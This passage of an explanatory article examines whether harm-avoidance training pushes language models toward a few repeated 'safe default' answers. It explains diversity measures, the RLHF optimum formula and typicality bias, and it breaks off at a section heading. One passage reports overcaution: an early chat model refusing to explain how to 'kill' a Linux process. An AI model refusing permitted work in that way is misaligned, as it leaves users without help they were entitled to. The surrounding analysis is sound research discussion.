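# How avoiding sensitive categories pushes model outputs toward a few safe defaults

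## What a safe default is, and what the claim about it says

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often receive requests with many acceptable answers. "Name a country" has nearly two hundred correct answers, and "invent a character for my story" has no fixed number. Yet a model given the same open request many times tends to repeat a few answers. One of several explanations researchers have offered is that the training developers use to keep models from causing harm or offence also steers them away from sensitive categories. These are kinds of content, such as race, religion, nationality or political opinion, that the training treats as likely to offend. On this account, answers involving those categories become less probable, and the lost probability shifts to a few bland substitutes.

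A single reply cannot reveal the pattern. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Elara Voss", a name that models give invented characters far more often than expected, although it appeared in no public record or published text before 2023. A user who asks once and gets Elara Voss has a usable name and no reason to suspect that models keep producing it. One of the thirteen researchers interviewed for the paper had enlisted her husband and a graduate student to type prompts into ChatGPT by hand, hundreds of times, to bring out its rarer behaviour.

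Such counting estimates the model's output distribution, meaning the probability of each possible answer to the same prompt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers "Name a country" with Canada 60% of the time, Kenya 30% and Peru 10%. Each reply is one draw from that distribution. The distribution is lopsided even though all three answers are correct.

### Where the distribution comes from

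A model writes a reply one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Training sets those probabilities in stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), describes the stages in their usual order.

Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet answer questions. When Lambert gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush and then with fragments of web pages about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Everything done to turn a base model into an assistant is called post-training.

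Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect example requests with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers token by token. This stage includes no answers marked as bad.

Preference tuning works on whole answers and marks some as worse than others. People, or models used in their place, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The assistant then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the model produced by the previous stage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but trains the assistant directly on the compared pairs, without a reward model.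 On a request like "Name a country", where every answer is correct, anything else the judges happen to like can decide the score.

Harm-avoidance training, the part of post-training that penalises harmful or offensive answers, is spread across these stages. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as erotic content, privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of what an answer may contain. To make SFT examples, a model reads the prompt and the specification and writes an answer, and a second model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then train the assistant on the prompts and remaining answers without the specifications, so that it learns to apply the rules without seeing them.

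In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score each answer between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s), and the reward is h × s. A plainly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. When an answer is only partly safe, a safer but less helpful one can get a higher reward. In an invented example, a vivid answer with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.6 gets 0.54, while a duller one with helpfulness 0.7 and safety 1.0 gets 0.70.

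Sampling temperature, T, is set after training and also affects what users see. It controls how closely the software follows the model's probabilities when it picks a token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025).

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1, the probabilities in the invented example stay at 60, 30 and 10%. At T = 0.5 they become about 78, 20 and 2%, and at T = 2 about 47, 33 and 19%. As T approaches 0, the software picks Canada every time, and as T grows, the three countries approach equal probabilities. Canada remains the most likely answer at every setting in between, because temperature changes how far apart the probabilities of a one-word choice are but not their order.

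Setting the temperature may have no effect in practice. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) requested temperature 0 from 105 models through a commercial routing service. The spread of answers did not change for 47 of them, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. For these models, an outsider measures the distribution the company serves, which includes the effects of its sampling settings.

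### Default and safe default

In *Geography According to ChatGPT*, Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026) say a model has a default when it strongly favours one particular example of a category. In one of their tests, they sent "Name a country, please." to one model 200 times. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) define default behaviour as what a model does when the wording is neutral and nothing earlier in the conversation points one way or another. Combining the two definitions, we can call an answer a default if a model gives it far more often than its alternatives when the prompt leaves the choice open. If the user has set a story in Lagos, a Yoruba name for the hero is a response to the setting and tells us little about defaults.

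Asking a model the same question many times and counting its answers is enough to find a default. Calling an answer a default doesn't explain why it is the most common or imply that the model would struggle to give another. Dierking and colleagues distinguish defaults from steerability, which is how well a model adopts a perspective when told to. In their example, an assistant suggests a recipe with meat or dairy before it is told that the user is vegan. If it then switches, it has a default but can still give other answers.

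A safe default is an answer that a model gives most often because it seems unlikely to offend or harm. Nearly every default looks harmless, so harmlessness alone doesn't show that a default has this cause. For example, one of Parikh's prompts is "Name a tree". A model that always names the same tree has an inoffensive default, but no other tree would have offended anybody either, so inoffensiveness cannot explain why the model favors that one. The proper test is to train the same model again without the harm-avoidance part and see whether the answer is still the most common. If it is, harm avoidance was not needed to produce it. Outsiders can rarely run that experiment on a commercial model, and most of the evidence is less direct.

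If a user writes, "Give the family in my story a religion," a safe default might be a family that is "not especially religious", which the model gives in nearly every run because that answer is the least likely to upset anyone.

A refusal would be a reply that declines to assign a faith to fictional people. Harm-avoidance training can produce unwarranted refusals. Lambert reprints a reply from an early chat model that declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which just means stopping a program. A refusal may therefore have the same cause as a safe default, but the user can tell that a refusal gives no answer, and can argue or go elsewhere.

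A hedged answer would list Christian, Muslim, Hindu and non-religious families as options that could all suit the story, and leave the choice to the user. OpenAI's "safe-completion" is also different from a safe default. Yuan and colleagues use the term for a partial, high-level reply to a request whose full answer would be restricted, whereas a safe default is a full answer to a harmless request.

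A stereotype ties one attribute to another. A model that makes a family Hindu when told they run a corner shop, and Lutheran when told they farm in Iowa, is stereotyping. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) tests for this with prompts that mention that a friend is a teacher, or studies computer engineering, and ask for the friend's name. The test looks at how the answer changes with the job or field of study, whereas a default shows up when the prompt stays the same. A model can have both faults, though a stereotype is often offensive and so is a poor candidate for a *safe* default.

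A safe default is hard to distinguish from an answer the model has memorised. Suppose the family is Methodist in every run because a much-copied set of sample stories happened to contain a Methodist family. Counting answers cannot tell this from a safe default, since both are mild and repeated. Distinguishing them takes evidence about the training data or the training process. Parikh tries a simple version of this by checking whether the words the models use most are just the most common words in ordinary text. Janowicz and colleagues mention changes in alignment training and developers' efforts to stop models from stating falsehoods as other possible causes, neither of which need involve offence.

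### The claim in four premises

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) ask why models write so many stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, and they raise a question close to this claim. They suggest that future work test whether alignment makes models prefer the "safest" examples in their post-training data. "Safe" here means safe for work. They suspect that models learn to avoid adult material and copyrighted characters, which only partly overlap with race, religion and politics.

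The broader claim, that avoiding sensitive categories pushes models towards a few safe defaults and that this is a problem, rests on four premises:

1. Post-training concentrates a model's output distribution on fewer answers.
2. Post-training scores sensitive content lower than other content that is just as good.
3. The answers that come out on top do so because they are inoffensive.
4. The result misrepresents the world or the people in it.

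Each of them can be true while the others are false, and evidence for one is easily taken for evidence for all.

Model outputs can concentrate on a few answers even when none of the possible answers is offensive. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* that a model implicitly holds a distribution over possible answers and that post-training often collapses it onto one. They worry about medical diagnosis, where fever and abdominal pain may mean appendicitis or a kidney stone, and a model that always answers appendicitis is of limited use. Some narrowing is deliberate. Dierking and colleagues point out that post-training exists to make good behaviour reliable and bad behaviour rare, and that the same pressure can make legitimate alternatives less likely.

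A penalty on sensitive content need not concentrate outputs on a few defaults. It could rule out the handful of countries then at war and leave the relative probabilities of the other hundred and eighty unchanged. The penalty also may not affect ordinary open requests. Yuan and colleagues tested their method on prompts about things like wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private data, and giving a fictional family a religion is none of these. For the premise to hold, the penalty would have to extend to such requests, perhaps because judges mark down anything that feels risky, or because the model generalises from forbidden cases to similar ones.

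The claim depends mostly on its causal premise, which does not follow from concentration and a penalty. A penalty explains why the model avoids some answers, but not why it favours one of the many unpenalised answers over all the others. The reason might be familiarity or an accident of the sample data. The causal premise also does not strictly require a penalty. If the people who write SFT examples avoid religion out of tact, the model will learn to avoid it too, even if no score penalises mentioning it. Even a base model might lean towards inoffensive answers if the published text it learned from was already careful.

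Judging whether outputs misrepresent something requires a point of comparison. A model that gives every nurse in its stories the same background arguably implies something about nurses, whereas naming the same tree every time implies nothing false about forests. Wide distributions can misrepresent too, since a base model may reproduce the omissions in its source text. Janowicz and colleagues worry that geographic defaults will affect practical uses such as travel advice, with large numbers of people receiving the same few suggestions. They also had a model invent residents of Los Angeles and then pick out the ones with a criminal record, but the obvious data to compare the results with, police arrest figures, have racial biases of their own.

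## How the variety of outputs is measured

Researchers use several measures of variety to test whether post-training narrows a model's outputs. Different measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Counting short answers

For short answers such as country names, the simplest measure is the number of distinct answers in a batch of replies. It counts a country named once the same as one named 150 times, so it is a poor guide to defaults.

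Entropy takes the shares into account. If pᵢ is the share of replies that give answer i, then

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is zero when every reply is the same. With K possible answers, it reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when all of them are equally common.

Janowicz and colleagues provide real figures to work with. At temperature 0.3, GPT-5.1 answered "Name a country, please" with Japan in 168 of 200 replies, a share of 0.84. A third country, Brazil, turned up only when they raised the temperature to 1.0, so the other 32 replies were presumably all Canada. That gives

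H = −(0.84 × log₂ 0.84 + 0.16 × log₂ 0.16) ≈ 0.21 + 0.42 = 0.63 bits

If those 32 replies had named 32 different countries, the entropy would have been 1.43 bits, with Japan's share unchanged.

An entropy of H bits is hard to picture, so researchers often convert it into an effective number, 2^H, which is the number of equally likely answers with the same entropy. The two-country result corresponds to 1.6 effective countries, and the 33-country version corresponds to 2.7.

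Normalised entropy, H ÷ log₂ K, runs from 0 to 1, which allows comparisons between questions with different numbers of possible answers. Its value depends on what K counts. If K counts all 193 members of the United Nations, the two-country result scores 0.08 and the 33-country version scores 0.19. If K counts only the countries that appeared, the scores are 0.63 and 0.28. The order reverses because two countries at 84% and 16% are closer to an even split than 33 countries with one at 84%.

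Ecologists face the same problem with species and use a family of measures called Hill numbers:

D_q = (Σᵢ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The order q sets how much rare answers matter. The mathematics paper *Spread* (2012) lists the familiar cases. Order 0 is the number of distinct answers, and order 1 is the effective number defined above. Order 2 is 1 ÷ Σpᵢ², where Σpᵢ² is the probability that two replies picked at random match.

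| | Japan 168, Canada 32 | Japan 168, 32 others once each (invented) | Four countries, 50 each (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers (order 0) | 2 | 33 | 4 |
| Entropy, bits | 0.63 | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| Effective number (order 1) | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Hill number, order 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Entropy ÷ log₂ 193 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Entropy ÷ log₂ (answers seen) | 0.63 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

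The model that names 33 countries has lower entropy than the one that names four, and at order 2 its diversity is almost the same as that of the model that names two. The choice of order can also matter when a model changes over time. *The maximum entropy of a metric space* (2019) describes a community that loses some rare species while the remaining ones become more evenly distributed. The community's diversity falls at low orders and rises at high orders. A model update that dropped a few rarely named countries and split the answers more evenly among the rest could therefore count as a loss or a gain in diversity.

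Measured variety also depends on sample size. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots' memory features affect variety, compared batches of 5, 10 and 20 replies per request. Larger batches had more distinct answers and higher entropy under every condition, so comparisons between models need batches of equal size.

### Two wordings of one request

When Janowicz and colleagues changed the request to "Please name a country", GPT-5.1's most common answer changed from Japan to Canada. It answered Canada in 104 of 200 replies and, presumably, Japan in the other 96. Japan's share fell from 84% to 48%, far more than chance would produce in samples of this size. The effective number of answers rose from 1.6 to 2.0.

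An auditor who tried only the first wording would report that GPT-5.1 strongly defaults to Japan, while one who tried only the second would report a near-tie with Canada slightly ahead. Each result is accurate for its own prompt but not for requests for a country in general. With both wordings, every reply named one of two countries. Pooling the 400 replies doesn't help much, since Japan's pooled share of 66% describes neither prompt. An audit needs to test several paraphrases and report the shares for each.

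Harm avoidance might explain why Japan and Canada share the replies, since both seem uncontroversial. It can't explain why moving the word "please" changes which one the model names, because the move makes neither country more offensive. Janowicz and colleagues similarly argue that if a country is a default simply because it is the most common example in the training data, it is hard to see why so small a change would replace it. They present the test as exploratory, and it covers only one model, so how far other models shift is unknown.

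They also suggest measuring the strength of a default by the lowest temperature at which some other answer exceeds a chosen frequency. A higher temperature indicates a stronger default. The method only works on models where the temperature setting has an effect, which excludes many of those in Parikh's census.

### Answers that are partly alike

Entropy treats Norway and Sweden as no more alike than Norway and Chad. It is even less useful for stories, which almost never match word for word, so nearly every one would count as distinct. For longer text, researchers need a measure of how similar two replies are.

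Most use embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, e, so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Mean embedding distance is then

average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of replies

Cosine similarity is hard to interpret because nobody knows how high it must be for two replies to count as close. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) argued that models converge on the same ideas, partly because most pairs of replies to the same prompt had a cosine similarity above 0.8. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) reexamined those replies. Pairs answering unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look extreme. But pairs that answered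 the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them passed 0.8. Much of the apparent convergence therefore comes from answering the same question in the same chatty register. Some of it is real, since the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

Researchers also check similarity measures against human judgement. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people rate 90 pairs of replies for similarity of meaning and, separately, of form. Cosine similarity between whole replies correlated at 0.417 with the ratings for meaning. Matching the replies sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.606. For form, the correlation was 0.140, which was not statistically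 significant.

The result also depends on the embedding model. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. An embedding model built for meaning gives almost identical mean distances, 0.825 for the people and 0.824 for the language models. An embedding model built for style gives 0.348 for the people and 0.089 for the language models, which means the language models have about a quarter of the variety by that measure.

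The Leinster-Cobbold number, also from ecology, adds similarity to the Hill number:

D_q^Z = (Σᵢ pᵢ (Σⱼ zᵢⱼ pⱼ)^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

Here zᵢⱼ is the similarity between answers i and j, from 0 for completely unlike to 1 for identical. If different answers all have similarity 0, the formula reduces to the Hill number, and any similarity between them lowers the result. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) interprets the result as the effective number of completely dissimilar types. Suppose a model names Norway and Sweden equally often and we set their similarity at 0.5. At every order, the Hill number is 2 and the Leinster-Cobbold number is 1.33.

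Accounting for similarity between outputs can change which model ranks as most diverse. In *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026) asked OpenAI's image models for a picture of Vienna 30 times each and recorded the main landmark. GPT Image 1 showed St. Stephen's Cathedral in 97% of its pictures. The oldest model, DALL·E 2, had the highest Hill number at orders above about 1. When the measure treated two churches as more alike than a church and an opera house, the newest model, GPT Image 1.5, ranked first at orders above about 1.5. The evidence for this reversal is limited, because only two thirds of DALL·E 2's pictures contained a landmark the researchers could identify, and similarity between different landmarks ranged only from 0.20 to 0.33.

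The Vendi score skips the step of sorting replies into categories. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a table K that holds the similarity between every pair of n replies, with 1s where a reply meets itself. They divide the table by n and compute its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These are numbers that add up to one and show how the pattern in the table divides among independent directions. The score is

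VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score ranges from 1, when all the replies are identical and one direction accounts for everything, to n, when the n replies are completely unlike. One reply of Norway and one of Sweden, again with similarity 0.5, give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a Vendi score of 1.75, compared with a Leinster-Cobbold number of 1.33. The two measures are not comparable, although both are called effective numbers. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions of different orders. Low orders respond more to rare items, while the infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates and so is the natural choice for detecting defaults.

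Measures built on the same embeddings can give opposite results. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors on twelve topics from 15 models. By average cosine similarity within each model, "time" was the least varied topic. By two measures that count the directions in which replies scatter around their average, it was the second most varied and the most varied. Most of the replies were close to "time is a river", but they differed slightly in many directions. Prompts that asked for unusual imagery had a similar effect. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling images raised one of these direction counts by 66% within models, while the effective number of distinct ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could be due to chance.

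Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet validated measures of similarity in meaning at the scale and on the kinds of prompts that researchers now use them for. Names and countries can be counted, so claims about them are based on more reliable measurements than claims about stories and opinions.

### Variety within a reply and across replies

To detect defaults, researchers need to measure variety across separate replies, not within a single list. A model that lists ten countries when asked for ten may still answer Japan nearly every time someone asks for one.

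Counting replies that list several options together with replies that give only one can inflate a result. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled what each of 750 replies to "Write a metaphor about time" compared time to. Across all the comparisons, the effective number was 6.23. But 132 of the replies, mostly from five of the 15 models, listed several metaphors. Among the 617 replies that gave one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, and 85% compared time to a river. A list is useful to a person who can choose from it, but it doesn't show that a model asked for a single metaphor would often compare time to anything other than a river.

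Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared ways of generating varied solutions to school maths problems. When the model Qwen3-4B listed several different solutions in one reply, 68.1% of word sequences were distinct, compared with 42.8% when solutions were sampled independently. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because the lists contained fewer usable solutions and the distinct share tends to fall as text is added. But the share was still 61.8% when the researchers requested one new solution at a time, with the earlier ones in view, which produced about as many solutions as independent sampling. With all three methods, the average number of distinct final answers stayed between 1.04 and 1.13, which is desirable because each problem has one right answer. Wording can therefore vary a great deal while the answer stays the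 same.

A researcher can also ask a model to state how a population's answers would be distributed. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on cognitive tasks, uses both this method and repeated sampling with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On text tasks, the median divergence from people's answers was 0.11 when the model stated a distribution and 0.29 when the researchers sampled its answers ten times. Ten samples give only a coarse estimate of a distribution, which can itself increase the divergence. Still, a model may give a narrow range of answers even when it can describe the wide range that people give.

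Variety can also be measured across models. Qiu and colleagues followed five model families from 2024 to 2026, using 25 measures of content and form. Replies from the same model grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while replies from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. Someone who uses only one chatbot may therefore see more repetition than before, even though chatbots have grown less alike.

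### Distance from a comparator

The measures so far ignore which answers a model gives. A model that answered Canada 84% of the time and Japan 16% would have exactly the same entropy as one with the shares swapped. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the shares themselves. For a model's distribution P and a comparator Q, let M be their average, (P + Q) ÷ 2. Then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ ÷ mᵢ)

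The measure is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have no answer in common. It is 0.11 between the two wordings of the country request. Compared with a distribution that gives 193 countries equal shares, both wordings score 0.96. Scores this close to the maximum can't show that the most common answer has changed. The formula works with any comparison distribution, so it can't settle whether a model ought to name Tuvalu as often as India.

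*DiSCo* (2026) compares six models' default choices among 12 cultures with an equal split. The United Kingdom and the United States together took about 35% of the choices, twice their equal share. The study uses a related measure, Kullback-Leibler divergence, which equals the maximum possible entropy minus the observed entropy when the comparison is an equal split. The values ranged from 0.124 to 0.197. The highest value converts to an effective number of roughly ten cultures out of 12, so even the most concentrated model had a far milder default than GPT-5.1's two countries.

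### When a model is too varied

A model can also miss its target by varying too much, which researchers call over-dispersion. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested for errors in both directions. They take the probability that two independent replies to the same prompt match, C = Σpᵢ², and divide the model's value by the target's:

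R = C(model) ÷ C(target)

An R of 2 means the model's outputs have half the target's variety, measured by the order-2 Hill number. An R below 1 means the outputs are more varied than the target.

In one experiment, four small instruction-tuned models answered opinion questions in the role of a person of a given age, sex, education and other traits. The spread of their answers was compared with that of real respondents of the same description in three large surveys, where a ratio of 1 meant the spreads matched. Before training, three of the models gave answers that varied far too little, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, began between 0.99 and 1.10. After supervised fine-tuning on the full set of survey answers, all four were between 0.99 and 1.02. Fine-tuning on too little data could make the match worse. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.22 before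 it recovered.

Some of the same models were over-dispersed when they wrote Python programs for contest problems. For this task, the researchers measured the structural similarity of two programs instead of exact matches, and compared the models' programs with accepted human solutions. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models had ratios of 0.74 and 0.84, meaning their programs varied more than people's did, while the two Gemma models had ratios of 1.04 and 1.64. Fine-tuning on human solutions brought the Qwen models to 0.92 and 1.00 and both Gemma models to 0.97, which left one Qwen model about 8% below the human level of similarity. The Qwen figures from before fine-tuning are the weakest part of this evidence because they count only programs with valid syntax, which made up just 43% and 14% of those models' outputs.

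Skobelev and colleagues got cleaner evidence by training small models on artificial languages whose exact probabilities they knew. For each of two languages, they trained 100 models at each of 100 sample sizes. On one language, models that started from random weights were too varied at the smallest sample sizes and too narrow at most of the others. An untrained model spreads its probability widely, and a little training data removes only part of that spread. On the other language, models that started concentrated on a few common tokens were too narrow at the smallest sample size. The direction of the error therefore depends on the starting point, the data and how much of it there is, so learning by imitation has no built-in tendency to narrow a model.

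A ratio of 1 shows that the model has the right amount of variety, but its answers could still be the wrong ones. In the survey experiment, Skobelev and colleagues checked this by measuring the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's answers and the respondents', using natural logarithms, which give a maximum of about 0.69. Across models and surveys, the median fell from 0.070–0.381 to 0.003–0.012, so the shares of individual answers had also moved closer to the respondents'.

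## How post-training concentrates answers, even harmless ones

Given a reward model's scores and the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model, we can calculate the distribution that perfect RLHF would reach. It is often narrow, even when the answers are almost equally good.

### The distribution that training aims for

Let bᵢ be the probability of answer i before this stage of training, pᵢ its probability afterwards and rᵢ its reward. Training tries to maximise

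Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ − (1 ÷ β) Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ bᵢ)

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting distribution, which is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the probabilities move. The number β sets the balance between the two, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. (Many papers use β for the strength of the penalty itself, which is 1 ÷ β here.)

At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't raise the total any further. The gain from a little extra probability, rᵢ − (1 ÷ β)(ln(pᵢ ÷ bᵢ) + 1), must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for pᵢ gives

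pᵢ = bᵢ exp(βrᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ bⱼ exp(βrⱼ)

An answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(β × reward), divided by a sum that makes all the new probabilities add up to one. Dierking and colleagues point out that this formula also describes the goal of DPO.

Suppose a model is equally likely to name the dog in a story Biscuit, Pepper, Olive or Gravy, and the reward model scores the names 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. At β = 10, the values of exp(βr) are about 22,026, 8,103, 8,103 and 148. Dividing each value by their total gives each name's share.

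| | Reward | Before training | β = 10 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuit | 1.0 | 25% | 57% | 98.7% |
| Pepper | 0.9 | 25% | 21% | 0.7% |
| Olive | 0.9 | 25% | 21% | 0.7% |
| Gravy | 0.5 | 25% | 0.4% | almost 0 |
| Effective number | | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

Olive scores nearly as well as Biscuit, yet at β = 50 Olive comes up less than once in a hundred requests. Raising β from 10 to 50 increases the average reward only from 0.96 to 0.999, while the effective number of names falls from 2.7 to 1.1.

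Dividing one answer's share by another's shows why small gaps matter so much:

pᵢ ÷ pⱼ = (bᵢ ÷ bⱼ) × exp(β(rᵢ − rⱼ))

The probability ratio between two answers grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of training therefore produces collapse when it works correctly. They give 0.001 as a commonly used penalty strength, which is β = 1,000 in the notation here. If two answers start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 then makes the higher-reward one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

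*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that an answer's probability never falls to zero if it starts above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But in the dog example at β = 50, Gravy's probability is about one in 73 billion, so in practice no user will see it.

Reward gaps needn't reflect real differences in quality. Dierking and colleagues warn that a slight majority among human judges can turn into a strong preference in the model. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual assumption about such judgements, is that the log-odds of one answer beating another equal the difference between their rewards. If 55% of judges prefer Biscuit to Pepper, the gap is ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or 0.20. With only those two names, equally likely at the start, the trained model reproduces the judges' 55% split only at β = 1. It picks Biscuit 88% of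 the time at β = 10 and over 99.99% at β = 50.

When two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio between their probabilities stays what it was in the starting model, however uneven. The model in the earlier invented example answers "Name a country" with Canada 60% of the time, Kenya 30% and Peru 10%. If all three answers earn the same reward, the optimum is still 60, 30 and 10% at every β. Weakening the penalty doesn't raise Peru's share, because naming Peru more often earns no extra reward.

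Peru would need a reward advantage of ln(6) ÷ β to match Canada, which is 0.18 at β = 10 and 0.036 at β = 50. When the penalty is weak, a very small difference in score can replace one default with another, whatever its cause. The difference could come from a judge's preference for short words, or from a reward model that gives lower scores to words for religions or ethnic groups.

### What happens during training

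GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They asked it to pick 1 or 2 at random, and trained it with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with several penalty strengths and random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. In most runs it was 1, which the model already favoured before training.

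This goes further than the formula predicts, since a model that started with some 2s should have kept the same proportion of them. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on what happens before training reaches its optimum. They consider the reward alone, without the penalty, and write aᵢ for an answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Under idealised continuous training,

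rate of change of ln(pᵢ ÷ pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Each answer's update is its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so common answers get larger updates. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 50% of the time, another correct answer 30% of the time and wrong answers 20% of the time. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The more common one gets an update of 0.10 and the other gets 0.06, so the gap between them grows even though both earn the same reward. The gap stops growing only when the wrong answers are gone and the advantage reaches zero.

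In a simple grid world with four equally rewarded regions, Sinha and colleagues found that a standard algorithm settled mostly on one of them. When they divided each reward by how often the model had reached that outcome, the algorithm covered all four, which supports their diagnosis. Their claim that collapse is inevitable under this objective is too strong for training with a KL penalty, which pulls equally rewarded answers back towards their starting ratio, though only weakly when the penalty is small.

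The effect can also be much smaller in ordinary chat. GX-Chen and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on real user requests with a learned reward model. The average number of distinct kinds of reply went from 4.01 before training to 3.96 with one standard algorithm and 3.88 with another, differences well within the margin of error. The average variety in the replies' meaning fell by about an eighth. Real training runs stop long before the optimum, so the formula is better at predicting that variety will fall than how far.

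### Familiar answers get higher scores

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people judging answers reward familiar-sounding text as well as quality, so the more familiar of two equally good answers tends to win. They call this typicality bias. They cite psychology research showing that people come to like things they have encountered often, and that easy-to-read text seems truer and better.

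They model the reward for an answer as

r = r_true + α ln b + noise

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and b is its probability under a base model, which measures how typical the text is. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and checked whether the answer with the higher probability per token under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that was unusually typical for its pair (one standard deviation above the middle) was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely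 to get the higher helpfulness rating than one that was unusually atypical (one standard deviation below).

In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 54 to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. One of these, UltraFeedback, consists of judgements by GPT-4, so the preference also appears when a model is the judge.

A weakness of the HelpSteer comparison is that two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more predictable to a base model and actually more helpful, in which case part of α measures a reasonable preference for clarity.

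Putting this reward into the optimum gives

p ∝ b^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × r_true)

Among equally good answers, only the first factor matters. Lowering the sampling temperature also raises probabilities to a power, so typicality bias acts like a permanent reduction in temperature. With α = 0.57 and β = 10, the exponent is 6.7, which raises Canada's share in the country example from 60% to 99%.

That last figure may not apply to real models. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token of full-length answers, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a one-token answer the two are the same. For a 200-token answer, the average is a two-hundredth of the total, so the same α gives an exponent of about 1.03 and hardly any sharpening. The measured bias might therefore be strong enough to make a model repeat the same few country names but too weak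 to make its essays alike. Researchers could test this directly by training one model on ordinary judgements and another on judgements corrected for familiarity, then comparing their outputs.

Typicality bias and harm avoidance can favour the same answers, since familiar answers are often mild too. But typicality bias widens the gaps in probability between equally good answers without changing which is most likely, while a penalty on sensitive content can push the leading answer below a safer one. Typicality bias is therefore enough to explain a chatbot's default answer if it was already the base model's most likely one. If that answer was rare in the base model, something else must have made it more likely, possibly harm avoidance.

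### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

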